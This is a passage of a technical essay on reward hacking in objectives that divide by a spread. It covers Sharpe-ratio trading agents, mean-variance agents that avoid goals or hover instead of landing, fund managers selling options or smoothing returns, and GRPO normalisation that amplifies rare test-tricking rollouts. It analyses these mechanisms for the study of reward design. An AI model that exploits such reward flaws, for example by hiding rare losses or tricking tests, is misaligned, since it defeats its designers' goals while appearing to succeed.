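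A likely explanation is that their ratio did not subtract the interest on the safe asset. Suppose the safe asset earns a certain total of 1, and a full investment in the risky asset adds $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$. An investor who makes only a fraction $p$ of the full investment has a ratio of

$$\frac{1 + pm}{ps} = \frac{1}{ps} + \frac{m}{s}$$

which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Tamar and colleagues gave every policy a small minimum probability of choosing the risky asset, which kept the variance above zero. The Sharpe policy may have settled close to that minimum. Their algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, though, so the search may also have contributed.

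Whether this was reward hacking depends on what the investor wanted. The policy with limited variance suggests that it was, because that policy was also meant to be cautious but did not abandon the risky asset.

### Agents that avoid their goal

A reward can peak and then fall without any division. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, examined a method called mean-variance policy iteration, which subtracts a penalty for the variance of individual rewards. The method replaces each reward $r$ with

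$$\hat{r} = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $y$ is the average reward per step under the current policy. Like the differential Sharpe ratio, this is a downward-opening parabola.

Luo and colleagues ran their test in a six-by-six maze. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a fixed positive reward. The shortest route crosses a square whose reward is randomly −15, −1 or 13, with an average of −1. A slightly longer route avoids that square, so its total reward has no variance, and a cautious agent should take it.

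An untrained agent that wanders for the full 100 steps collects a discounted total of about −95, which makes $y$ about −0.095. With $\lambda$ set to 0.2, the modified reward peaks when the original reward is about 2.4. Larger rewards soon become penalties:

| Original reward | Modified reward |
|---|---|
| 13, the best result on the risky square | about −21 |
| 20, at the goal | about −61 |
| 40, at the goal | about −281 |

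Reaching the goal worth 20 is still the best choice, because the safe route ends with a total of about −70 and wandering ends with about −95. When the goal is worth 40, reaching it gives a much lower total than wandering, so the best policy under the modified reward is to avoid it. By the same arithmetic, the best policy switches from reaching the goal to avoiding it when the goal is worth about 23. This matches the experiment, in which the method found the safe route when the goal was worth 20 and failed when it was worth 40.

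Doubling the goal's reward did not make the safe route riskier, because the goal always gave the same reward and the route's total reward still had zero variance. But the method measures how much rewards differ from one step to the next, so a single large reward after ten small penalties produces high variance. According to Luo and colleagues, raising the goal's reward from 10 to 20 increases this per-step variance from 10 to about 36.

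The maze shows what can happen when an objective treats a large, certain reward as risk. Mean-variance policy iteration subtracts variance rather than dividing by it, so this is not evidence about ratios in particular, but a ratio of mean to standard deviation can do the same if it uses individual rewards. Three methods that penalise the variance of the total reward also did worse when the goal was worth 40. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the squared totals in those methods' updates, which make learning sensitive to the size of the rewards.

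The same problem prevented a simulated spacecraft from landing. In Luo and colleagues' version of the task, coming to rest earns 100, and landing on the right-hand side adds a large random amount. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the 100 becomes about −1,900 before the term in $y$ is added, and the agent trained with mean-variance policy iteration did not learn to land. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, a lander that maximised the discounted sum of its rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the episode ended, while one trained on the sum alone landed smoothly. The paper's explanation is that a safe landing brings a large reward and a crash brings a large penalty, so an agent trained to avoid extremes stays off the ground.

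The designer's goal is much clearer here than in the portfolio experiment, because a lander is meant to land rather than hover until time runs out. If hovering scores higher than landing, as the explanation implies, the agent is reward hacking.

### Dividing by the market's volatility

A reward that looked like a Sharpe ratio had no such effect on agents trading natural gas. Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on contracts from the Dutch gas market, using data from 2017 to 2022. An agent could hold up to ten contracts, betting on a rise or a fall, and could buy or sell up to three a day. Its reward was

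$$c_t\,\frac{\Delta_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}}$$

where $c_t$ is the number of contracts it holds, $\Delta_{t+1}$ is the next change in price, and $\sigma_{t+1}$ is the standard deviation of the ten latest price changes.

The denominator measures the market's volatility, and the agent cannot change it because the prices are historical. Doubling the number of contracts doubles the reward but would leave a Sharpe ratio of the agent's own profits unchanged. The agent therefore has no incentive to trade less or to make its profits steadier. Dividing by volatility only gives a price change less weight when the market has been volatile.

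Hêche and colleagues measured risk by counting the high-volatility days on which an agent held at least seven contracts. They expressed this as a percentage of the high-volatility days on which the riskiest possible policy would have done the same. For comparison, they used Extra-Trees, a model trained to predict whether the price will rise or fall, without considering volatility. It averaged about 40% over four test periods. Of the seven reinforcement learning agents that maximised expected reward, six took more risk, averaging between 41% and 61%, and one took less, averaging 27%.

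The risk-adjusted reward did seem to improve profits. Hêche and colleagues report that their early agents performed poorly when trained on raw profit, and only slightly better when profit was converted to a z-score. Their first promising results came after they divided profit by recent volatility. They suggest that the division helped by normalising the reward, not by making the agents cautious. The formula is consistent with that explanation, because it calculates volatility from ten price changes, including the one being rewarded. If the other nine were zero, the reward would be a little over 3 per contract however large that change was.

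Hêche and colleagues report that training on the normalised reward increased the raw profit that the designers wanted, which is the opposite of reward hacking. But their comparison was informal. They give no figures for the agents trained on raw profit, and they measured all profits without trading costs.

Agents became cautious when they were trained to maximise conditional value at risk, the average of their worst outcomes, instead of expected reward. One algorithm, C51, earned an average profit of 882 when it maximised expected reward and 143 when it considered only the worst 10% of outcomes. Its share of risky days fell from 43% to 14%. Another algorithm, IQN, made a profit of exactly zero in three of the four test periods under the same 10% objective, which suggests that it stopped trading. The market-volatility denominator in its reward was unchanged, so the new objective must account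 for the difference.

### Training on American stock sectors

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, the denominator does depend on the agent's own behaviour. The agent divided its money each day between cash and 11 sectors of the American stock market. Researchers at J.P. Morgan trained it on five years of prices at a time and ran ten one-year tests on later prices, from 2012 to 2021. They compared it with a standard method that chose the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio it could find using the previous 60 days of data.

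| Average over ten tests | Agent | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Annual standard deviation | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.17 | 0.68 |

The agent's higher ratio came from a higher return as well as a lower spread, so it had not simply moved into cash. Its largest fall from a previous high was 33%, almost the same as the standard method's. But both methods aimed for a high Sharpe ratio, and the study did not include an agent trained on raw returns, so the results do not show how much return the agent gave up for steadier profits. The tests also left out trading costs, which could have affected the two methods differently.

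Because the differential ratio is only an approximation, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the exact ratio in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*. Each day's reward is the Sharpe ratio of all the returns so far minus the previous day's ratio. If the ratio goes from 0.4 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, the agent receives 0.3 and then −0.1. The intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added, so the total over an episode equals the final ratio. For this to work, the agent's observations also include the average return so far, the average squared return and the number of days.

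Nägele and colleagues rebuilt the stock-sector experiment and compared the two rewards. In the training years, agents reached an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33 with the exact reward and 10.51 with the differential one. The averages dropped to 1.35 and 1.43 in the validation years, which were used to select agents, and to 0.51 and 0.53 in the test years. The exact reward therefore improved the ratio on prices the agents had trained on, but had no detectable benefit on new prices. Nägele and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting, meaning that the agents learned details of the training years that did not recur later.

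An agent rewarded for raw profit could overfit in the same way, so the gap between training and test scores is not evidence that the agents exploited the denominator. But overfitting may lead some daily gains to exceed the level at which the differential reward peaks. If the reported ratios are annual, as their size suggests, a training score of 10.51 corresponds to a daily ratio of about 0.66, and the reward peaks at about 3.3 times the average daily gain. If returns were normally distributed, about one daily return in fifteen would exceed that level. An agent could therefore have a regular incentive to limit its gains during training, though that incentive would almost disappear in the tests.

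*Recursive Reward Aggregation* also trained on the exact ratio, but changed the learning algorithm instead of the daily returns. The agent estimated the mean and variance of a whole sequence of returns and combined them into a ratio. On the same stock-sector task, its test ratio averaged 1.12 over five training runs.

| Study | Training reward or objective | Average test Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
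| *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* | Differential ratio | 1.17 |
| Nägele and colleagues | Differential ratio | 0.53 ± 0.26 |
| Nägele and colleagues | Exact ratio, as daily changes | 0.51 ± 0.09 |
| *Recursive Reward Aggregation* | Differential ratio | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| *Recursive Reward Aggregation* | Exact ratio, as daily changes | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| *Recursive Reward Aggregation* | Exact ratio, from estimated mean and variance | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

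The advantage of the last method is uncertain. The plus-or-minus figures in the bottom three rows are standard deviations across five runs, and each is larger than the differences between the averages. If the runs are independent, the last method's lead over each of the other two is only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The differential ratio scored 1.17, 0.53 and 0.29 in three implementations of much the same experiment, so implementation details may matter at least as much as the choice between an approximate and an exact ratio.

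These comparisons of exact and approximate rewards would not reveal reward hacking if it had happened, because the agents are evaluated on the same quantity they were trained to maximise. An agent that halved its return and cut its standard deviation by two thirds would appear to have improved. To detect the loss, a researcher would need to train otherwise identical agents on raw returns and on the ratio, then report the mean and standard deviation of each group's returns.

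There is therefore little direct evidence of hacking in trading agents. Of these experiments, only the one by Tamar and colleagues shows an agent trained on a Sharpe ratio avoiding almost all risky investment. It used a simulated market with two assets and a ratio that counted interest earned without risk as profit. In 2001, Moody and Saffell compared the differential ratio with profit as a training objective and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, found that the ratio gave more consistent returns. But the ratio rewards consistency, which an agent could achieve with or without sacrificing profit.

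Other statements about the danger are only warnings. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* says that redesigning a reward by hand can lead to reward hacking, citing earlier work on the general problem. It also argues that the mismatch between the differential ratio and the exact one could produce worse policies. Its trading experiment is consistent with this second claim, but the results are too noisy to confirm it, and no agent in the experiment raised its ratio in a way that harmed its owner.

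## Short windows: noisy ratios and losses that go unseen

An agent never observes its true Sharpe ratio. It estimates the mean and standard deviation from a window of recent returns, and the estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The returns in the window may be better or worse than the policy usually earns, just by chance. The window may also leave out part of the range of returns the policy can produce, such as a crash that comes once in several years. Averaging over many windows reduces the first error but may not reduce the second.

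### The error in an estimated ratio

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far an estimated ratio is likely to be from the true one. When returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + S^2/2}{T}}$$

where $S$ is the true ratio per period and $T$ is the number of returns in the window. The 1 comes from the error in the mean, and $S^2/2$ comes from the error in the standard deviation.

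A policy with a true annual ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of $1/\sqrt{252}$, or about 0.063. Over a 20-day window, the standard error of the estimated daily ratio is about 0.22. Multiplying by $\sqrt{252}$ gives an annualised standard error of about 3.5, so about a third of all windows have an annualised ratio below −2.5 or above 4.5. Over a one-year window, the annualised standard error is about 1, as large as the ratio itself, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about a hundred years of returns.

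Almost all of this error comes from estimating the mean in the numerator. At a daily ratio of 0.063, $S^2/2$ is only 0.002. With 20 days of data, the estimated standard deviation is typically wrong by about 16%, while the estimated mean is typically wrong by about three and a half times its true value. Knowing the exact standard deviation would therefore make the ratio only slightly less noisy.

Measuring returns more often does not help much either. Recording them every five minutes instead of once a day gives about 1,560 returns in a 20-day window and cuts the error in the standard deviation from 16% to about 2%. But the average return over the window depends only on the portfolio's starting and ending values (exactly so for logarithmic returns), which daily data already include. The annualised standard error of the ratio therefore stays at about 3.5. Running more episodes in a simulator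 does help, because each episode supplies new returns instead of subdividing the old ones.

Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, points out that the estimated ratio multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$ is Student's t-statistic, which statisticians use to test whether a mean differs from zero. Results about the t-test therefore apply to the Sharpe ratio too, including a rule of thumb for how much data a test needs. At the usual 5% significance level, an investor needs about $2.7/S^2$ years of returns, where $S$ is now the annual ratio, to have an even chance of showing that a policy makes money. A policy with a ratio of 1 needs 2.7 years, or 6.2 years for an 80% chance. For 20 days to give an even chance, the true annual ratio would have to be nearly 6.

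With very few returns, the estimate is also biased away from zero. Benhamou (2018), in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond*, calculates that a positive ratio estimated from three returns is too high by 77% on average. The excess falls to about 8% with 12 returns and below 2% with 48. A worse problem with three returns is that the estimate has infinite variance, because all three may fall very close together. In about one window in a hundred, the estimated standard deviation is less than a tenth of the true one. With 20 returns this almost never happens, and the bias of about 4% is much smaller than the random error.

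### Choosing among noisy scores

Noise of this size makes it hard to rank policies. If one policy has a true annual ratio of 1 and another has a ratio of 2, and the agent scores each on a separate 20-day window, the worse policy gets the higher score about 42% of the time. With a year of returns for each, this still happens about 24% of the time. Scoring both policies on the same days would help if their returns move together, because much of the noise would then cancel out in the comparison.

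Comparing more policies makes the winning score less reliable, because the winner is more likely to have won by luck. For example, 100 policies with no skill each have a true ratio of zero. If each is scored on 20 independent days and the errors are normally distributed, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors above zero on average, which is an annualised ratio of nearly 9. The exact figure is somewhat higher, because Student's t produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution. With 10,000 policies, the normal approximation gives nearly 14.

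An example in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how extreme a ratio of 9 is. The paper describes hypothetical analysts who always know which half of the companies in their industry will do better over the coming year. Buying the better half and betting against the worse half, with equal amounts in each industry, would have returned an average of 64% a year between 1981 and 1999, with no losing years. This impossible strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, partly because some years were much better than others, which the ratio counts as risk. The luckiest of 100 policies with no skill would be expected to show twice that ratio after 20 days.

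A good policy can easily lose such a contest. If 99 policies have no skill and one has a true annual ratio of 2, the good policy comes first only about 4% of the time over a 20-day window and about a third of the time over a one-year window.

A policy gradient makes high-scoring rollouts more probable, whether they scored well through skill or luck. How much harm this does depends on where the asset returns come from. A simulator can generate new returns for every episode, so different actions get lucky each time and most of the noise averages out, though it still slows learning. Historical prices contain the same lucky days on every pass, so the agent can learn them. This may partly explain why Nägele and colleagues' agents did so much better in their training years than in the test years.

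A policy chosen by luck may be no worse than the ones it beat, so choosing it is not in itself reward hacking. Error that favours a particular kind of policy is more worrying, because training will then move towards that kind.

### Windows in which almost nothing happens

A policy that rarely acts often produces nearly identical returns within a short window, and the floor in the ratio's denominator then determines the score. For example, an agent that trades on a random 5% of days is idle throughout about 36% of all 20-day windows, though it would almost never be idle for a whole year.

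Suppose the idle account earns 0.01% interest a day, which the designer forgot to subtract, and the floor on the standard deviation is $10^{-8}$. The standard deviation is zero, so the window's daily ratio is $0.0001/10^{-8}$, or 10,000. A policy with a true annual ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of 0.063, so one idle window adds more to the total score than 100,000 ordinary windows from that policy.

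If the agent's return doubles from 0.01% to 0.02% on one of the 20 days, the mean rises by 5%, but the standard deviation rises from zero to about 0.002%, and the ratio drops from 10,000 to 4.8. But an agent that pays a fee of 0.01% every day scores −10,000, and it can bring that score close to zero by taking almost any random risk.

Subtracting the interest removes the score of 10,000, because an idle window then scores zero. But if the agent makes a single profit in an otherwise idle window, its daily ratio is $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23 (3.6 annualised). The size of the profit makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the floor, so a gain of 0.01% scores the same as a gain of 10%.

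### Skew, fat tails and repeated trials

Lo's formula for independent returns needs a correction when the returns are not normally distributed. Pav gives a version that Mertens derived:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 - \gamma_3 S + \frac{\gamma_4 + 2}{4}S^2}{T}}$$

Here $\gamma_3$ is the skew, which is negative when a policy has a few unusually large losses, and $\gamma_4$ is the excess kurtosis, which is positive when extreme returns are more common than under a normal distribution. Both are zero for normal returns. A policy with a monthly ratio of 0.3, a skew of −2 and an excess kurtosis of 10 has a standard error about a third larger than that of a policy with the same ratio and normal returns. With the same skew and kurtosis but a daily ratio of 0.063, the standard error is only about 7% larger, because the ratio multiplies both corrections.

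Autocorrelation, a tendency for each return to resemble the one before, also adds error. If a good day usually follows a good day, 20 days contain less information than 20 independent draws. When the correlation between neighbouring returns is $\nu$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{(1+\nu)/(1-\nu)}$, so a correlation of 0.2 makes the error 22% larger. Pav confirmed this correction by simulation for policies with a true ratio of zero.

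The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2012, turns an estimate and its standard error into a level of confidence. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio* gives it as

$$\text{PSR}(c) = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat{S} - c}{\widehat{\text{SE}}}\right)$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the estimated ratio, $c$ is a benchmark that the true ratio should exceed, $\widehat{\text{SE}}$ is the standard error corrected for skew and kurtosis, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a probability under the normal curve. The result equals one minus the p-value of a test that the true ratio is no higher than $c$. In one example, a Bitcoin trading strategy had an annualised ratio of about 1 after 136 months. At 95% confidence, Portfolio Optimizer calculates that it would need about 184 months to show that its true ratio exceeds even 0.75.

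This calculation treats the policy as the only one tried. The luckiest of the 100 policies with no skill has an annualised ratio of 9 after 20 days, which gives it a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of about 99% against a benchmark of zero. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for selecting the best of many trials and for non-normal returns. According to the documentation for fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, the function keeps the formula but raises the benchmark to the highest ratio expected from the same number of independent trials. For the 100 policies, that benchmark is about 8.9, and the luckiest policy's score drops from about 99% to about 51%.

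To apply the deflated ratio to a learning agent, someone has to decide how many trials the agent has made. Training may pass through thousands of slightly different versions of a policy, and these are far from independent. Neither measure can correct for a loss that has not happened yet, because the skew and kurtosis are estimated from the same window as the ratio. Pav warns that the corrected standard error can also be wrong when the skew is extreme.

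### Losses that the window leaves out

A policy might earn about 1 at most steps, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but lose 120 on a random 1% of steps. It then loses 0.21 a step on average, and its true ratio is about −0.02. About 82% of 20-step windows contain none of these large losses, and in those windows its ratio is about 2. A policy that has no such losses and earns an average of 0.5 a step, with a standard deviation of 1, has a ratio of 0.5, so in most windows the losing policy scores about four times as high.

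The remaining windows, which contain losses, barely correct this. A window with one loss of 120 has a mean of about −5 and a standard deviation of about 26, which gives a ratio of −0.19. The loss lowers the mean but also raises the standard deviation. For a window of $T$ steps, the ratio approaches $-1/\sqrt{T-1}$ as a single loss grows, so with 20 steps one loss, however large, cannot push it below about −0.23. Averaged over all windows, the losing policy still scores about 1.6. If each loss were 1,200 instead of 120, the policy would lose 11 a step and the average score would still be about 1.6.

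An agent trained to maximise the average ratio over such windows would therefore choose the losing policy even with unlimited data. If the true objective is the average amount earned, this is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. Pooling all the returns and dividing once would give the losing policy its true ratio of −0.02 and rank it last. But pooling works only if the data contain the losses, and an agent trained on a few hundred steps of history may never encounter one.

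### Selling options to raise the ratio

Fund managers can produce returns like these with options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at the strike. The seller of either option receives a payment, called the premium, and keeps it whatever happens. A manager who holds a stock index can sell calls on it, which gives up gains above the strike, or sell puts, which adds losses when the index falls below the strike.

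Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how far a manager with no skill could raise the Sharpe ratio in this way. In their main example, the index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, the interest rate is 5%, and the index has a ratio of 0.631. Selling 0.843 calls for each unit of the index, with a strike about 1% above the starting price, raises the ratio to 0.731. With one kind of call and one kind of put the manager can reach 0.743. A manager who could trade options at every strike would reach

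$$S_* = \sqrt{\exp\left(\frac{(\mu - r)^2}{\sigma^2}\,T\right) - 1}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $r$ the interest rate, $\sigma$ the volatility and $T$ here the length in years of the period over which the manager measures each return. In the example this comes to 0.748. One option contract therefore captures 86% of the possible gain.

The options in this calculation are fairly priced, so the manager is not profiting from other people's mistakes. Investors value money more after a crash, so they pay more for crash insurance than it pays out on average. The strategy that maximises the ratio sells that insurance. It also sells the highest gains, because they count as risk. This produces a regular, modest profit with an occasional very large loss. The strategy beats the index only when the index returns between about −4% and 25%.

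The version with two options sells 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the starting price. In the model, the index ends the year below that strike only about 4% of the time. If the index falls by 20%, it keeps 80% of its starting value, while the manager keeps about 59%, before counting premiums worth nearly 5%. The chance that the manager owes nothing on the puts for five years in a row is about 82%. Economists call this a peso problem, in which a rare event affects what investors should expect but is missing from the record.

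The calculated ratios already allow for the crashes at their true frequency, and the gains depend heavily on how often the manager measures returns. These figures are for an index with a volatility of 15%:

| Expected return above interest | Index, yearly returns | Best possible, yearly | Gain | Gain with monthly returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.323 | 0.343 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.631 | 0.748 | 18.6% | 1.4% |
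| 15% | 0.923 | 1.311 | 42.0% | 2.8% |

In the cases Goetzmann and colleagues considered, the gain ranged from 5% to 42% with yearly returns and from 0.4% to 2.8% with monthly ones. When the index earns 10% above interest with a volatility of 20%, the gain in the yearly ratio looks like an extra return of about 1.4 percentage points a year, although the manager has added nothing.

The share of return lost by discarding gains depends on the measuring period in the same way. A fund with a monthly ratio of 0.6 would maximise that ratio by discarding only the part of any monthly return more than 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which wastes about 5% of its average return. To maximise a ratio of yearly returns, the same fund would discard the part of any yearly return above a level 1.14 standard deviations below the mean, which wastes about 60%. A longer measuring period therefore strengthens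 the incentive to discard gains, so designers should not simply lengthen it to reduce noise in the reward. Using more periods of the same length reduces the noise without adding to the incentive.

A high ratio in a short record may come much more from the absence of a crash than from the true gain in the table. Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* account, they say its success seems to have come partly from selling puts on American stock indices. The fund's manager reportedly promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

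Integral is a single case, and its manager may have had other reasons for selling puts. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* notes that fund managers may take on tail risk without meaning to manipulate anything. Still, the incentive to game performance measures seems to persist even when trading costs are high. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007), a later paper by the same four economists as *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, found that gaming can have a substantial effect on popular measures despite such costs. It also proposed a measure that resists gaming.

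A manager can also raise the ratio without using options, by changing how much they invest partway through the measuring period. Suppose the best available strategy has a ratio of 0.6 and the returns so far have a standard deviation of 15%. Under Goetzmann and colleagues' formula, a manager who has averaged 2% above interest should aim for about 30% above interest in the remaining time, while one who has averaged 14% should aim for only about 8%. If the average so far is negative, the formula implies borrowing as much as possible.

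Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang (2007) reached a similar result for managers who trade continuously to maximise a Sharpe ratio over a short period. In their numerical experiments, this short-term focus significantly harmed investors with a longer horizon, even one not much longer than the manager's. The harm was greater when expected returns tended to revert to their average.

### Smoothing the record

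Options change the manager's true returns, but a manager may also be able to change only the reported returns. Some assets, such as private loans or buildings, rarely trade, so a fund has to estimate their value each month. If the estimate moves gradually towards the true value, the fund spreads each gain or loss over several months. This lowers the monthly standard deviation without changing the average return.

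Suppose a fund reports the average of this month's true return and last month's. If the true returns are independent, this halves the variance of the reported returns and raises the monthly ratio by 41%, although the investors own the same assets. Averaging over three months raises it by 73%. Two-month averaging raises the ratio of yearly returns by only about 2%, because nearly all of each gain or loss still falls in the same year.

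Smoothing leaves a trace in the form of autocorrelation. In the two-month example, neighbouring reported returns have a correlation of 0.5. Analysts usually convert a monthly ratio to a yearly one by multiplying by $\sqrt{12}$, which assumes that the correlation is zero. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, give a formula for the error when each return depends on the one before it and the correlation fades over time. By that formula, a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring months makes the converted ratio 20% too high, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it 63% too high. (Their text states the direction of the error the wrong way round.)

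Lo found that autocorrelation in monthly returns can overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for it can change the ranking of funds dramatically. Honest appraisals of assets that seldom trade can also produce autocorrelation, so its presence does not prove that the funds smoothed their returns on purpose.

### What a learning agent would need

These results all concern fund managers and the measures investors use to judge them. Goetzmann and colleagues derived their strategies with algebra, and no agent in the trading experiments described earlier could sell options. Whether a learning agent would find similar strategies depends on what it can do, what its reward includes and how much data it has.

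An agent can produce some of these payoffs without an options market. It can imitate the sale of a call by holding less of the index as prices rise and more as they fall. Goetzmann and colleagues' strategy with 0.843 calls per unit of the index never requires borrowing, so in their idealised market an agent that moves money between stocks and cash could come close to it. The strategy with 2.58 puts would require borrowing. However, if prices move smoothly and the reward uses daily returns, imitation has little effect on the ratio, because the losses build up over many days and appear in the standard deviation. To hide a loss from most windows, the agent needs an action whose loss is rare and sudden. Examples outside finance might include running a machine close to its breaking point or skipping maintenance.

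The agent's reward must also not fully reflect the loss. This can happen if the training data contain no crash, or if the designer computes a separate ratio for each short window, which limits the penalty for a loss of any size. An agent that adjusts its risk partway through a period needs to know how it has done so far, as the agents of Nägele and colleagues did. Smoothing also requires some influence over the recorded values from which the designer calculates the reward.

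Finally, the improvement has to be large enough for the agent to detect. Selling calls raises the true yearly ratio from 0.631 to 0.731. If the agent tried each strategy in separate, independent years, it would need roughly 240 years of returns from each before the difference was as large as its standard error. No historical record is that long, but a simulator could generate enough data, and testing both strategies in the same simulated years would reduce the number needed. A missing crash is much easier to exploit. In the constructed example, the losing policy had a ratio of 2 in most windows and the honest one had a ratio of 0.5, so an agent could detect the difference within a few windows. It would not need to understand insurance or intend to hide anything, since each step towards the losing policy would usually raise its reward.

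## Dividing by a group's spread: how small reward differences become large updates

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group of answers, not by the spread of returns over time. When the answers earn almost the same reward, the spread is small, so dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a full-sized update.

Suppose a reward model, a network trained to score answers, scores four answers to one prompt at 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, and four answers to another prompt at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows sample standard deviations, which divide the sum of squared deviations by $n-1$ instead of $n$.

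| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 | 0.5015 | 0.00129 | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.29 | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 |

GRPO gives the best answer in each group the same advantage, although the best answer's margin over the group's mean is a thousand times smaller in the first group than in the second. A floor of $10^{-6}$ in the denominator would shrink the first group's advantages by less than 0.1%.

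Dividing by the spread is useful if the reward model is accurate to a thousandth of a point, because with only the mean subtracted, the policy would learn almost nothing from the first prompt. If the reward model is less accurate, the policy may learn an arbitrary ranking of the responses.

### The largest advantage a rollout can get

The division also sets a ceiling on any one advantage. In a group of $n$ rollouts, the advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to $n-1$. If one advantage is $z$, the others must add up to $-z$. Their squares are smallest when they are all equal, at $-z/(n-1)$ each, and then come to $z^2/(n-1)$ in total. So

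$$z^2 + \frac{z^2}{n-1} \le n-1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |z| \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A rollout reaches the ceiling when all the others earn the same reward as each other. (With the ordinary standard deviation, the ceiling is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is where the earlier figure of 1.73 for one right answer in four came from.)

If one rollout among 16 earns a reward and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If eight of the 16 earn the reward, each successful rollout gets only 0.97. A lone success therefore gets almost four times the advantage of a common one. If we subtracted the mean without dividing by the spread, it would get only about 1.9 times as much.

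This matters when the lone success is a hack. Suppose a model attempts a program beyond its ability 16 times, and 15 attempts fail while the other tricks the test. The trick gets an advantage of 3.75, and no honest solution competes with it. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a language model to write programs for graphics processors, gives a similar account, in which rare hacks are strongly reinforced.

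Dividing by the group's spread gives a rare honest solution an equally large advantage, and it limits the harm from hacks with enormous scores. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, a hack scoring 100 among 15 zeros would have an advantage of about 94. The division cuts that to 3.75. It also raises the advantage of a hack scoring 0.01 to 3.75, so the added danger comes from small rewards in groups where little else varies.

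### Images with almost the same score

Image generators often produce such groups because pictures made from one prompt tend to look alike. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models give these pictures very similar scores. Normalising the scores creates what the paper calls an illusory advantage. The training algorithm treats a negligible gap as a large difference in quality, and the generator learns whatever produced the gap.

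They factor the standard deviation out of the gradient as $1/\sigma$ and conclude that updates grow as the spread shrinks. That is true if the gaps between scores stay the same, but in a tightly clustered group the gaps are small too, so the two effects cancel, as they do for the four answers scored around 0.5. Near-equal groups therefore get updates as large as other groups', which is enough to make the generator exploit small flaws in the reward model.

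Wang and colleagues trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the reward kept rising, but the images collapsed into oversaturated colour at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the reward also rose while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 had the smaller spread within groups and failed earlier, which is consistent with a small spread enlarging the updates, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

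They then replaced each image's score with its win rate, the proportion of the other images in its group that it beats in one-to-one comparisons. One version kept UnifiedReward but used its scores only to decide which image won. The full method, Pref-GRPO, used a separate model that picks the better of two images. The table gives their results on two tests of how well images match their prompts, plus an automatic aesthetic score that they did not use in training.

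| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rate from pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 made images match their prompts less well, but the aesthetic score still rose slightly. Training on UnifiedReward improved all three measures even though the images drifted darker. The evidence of hacking therefore comes mainly from looking at the images. The automatic measures may have failed to detect the damage, or the versions tested may have come from before the worst damage occurred.

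Computing win rates from UnifiedReward's own scores greatly reduced the dark drift, so a better reward model can't fully explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues credit the wider spread of win rates, which range from 0 to 1. But GRPO still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels any overall widening. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are once again −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16.

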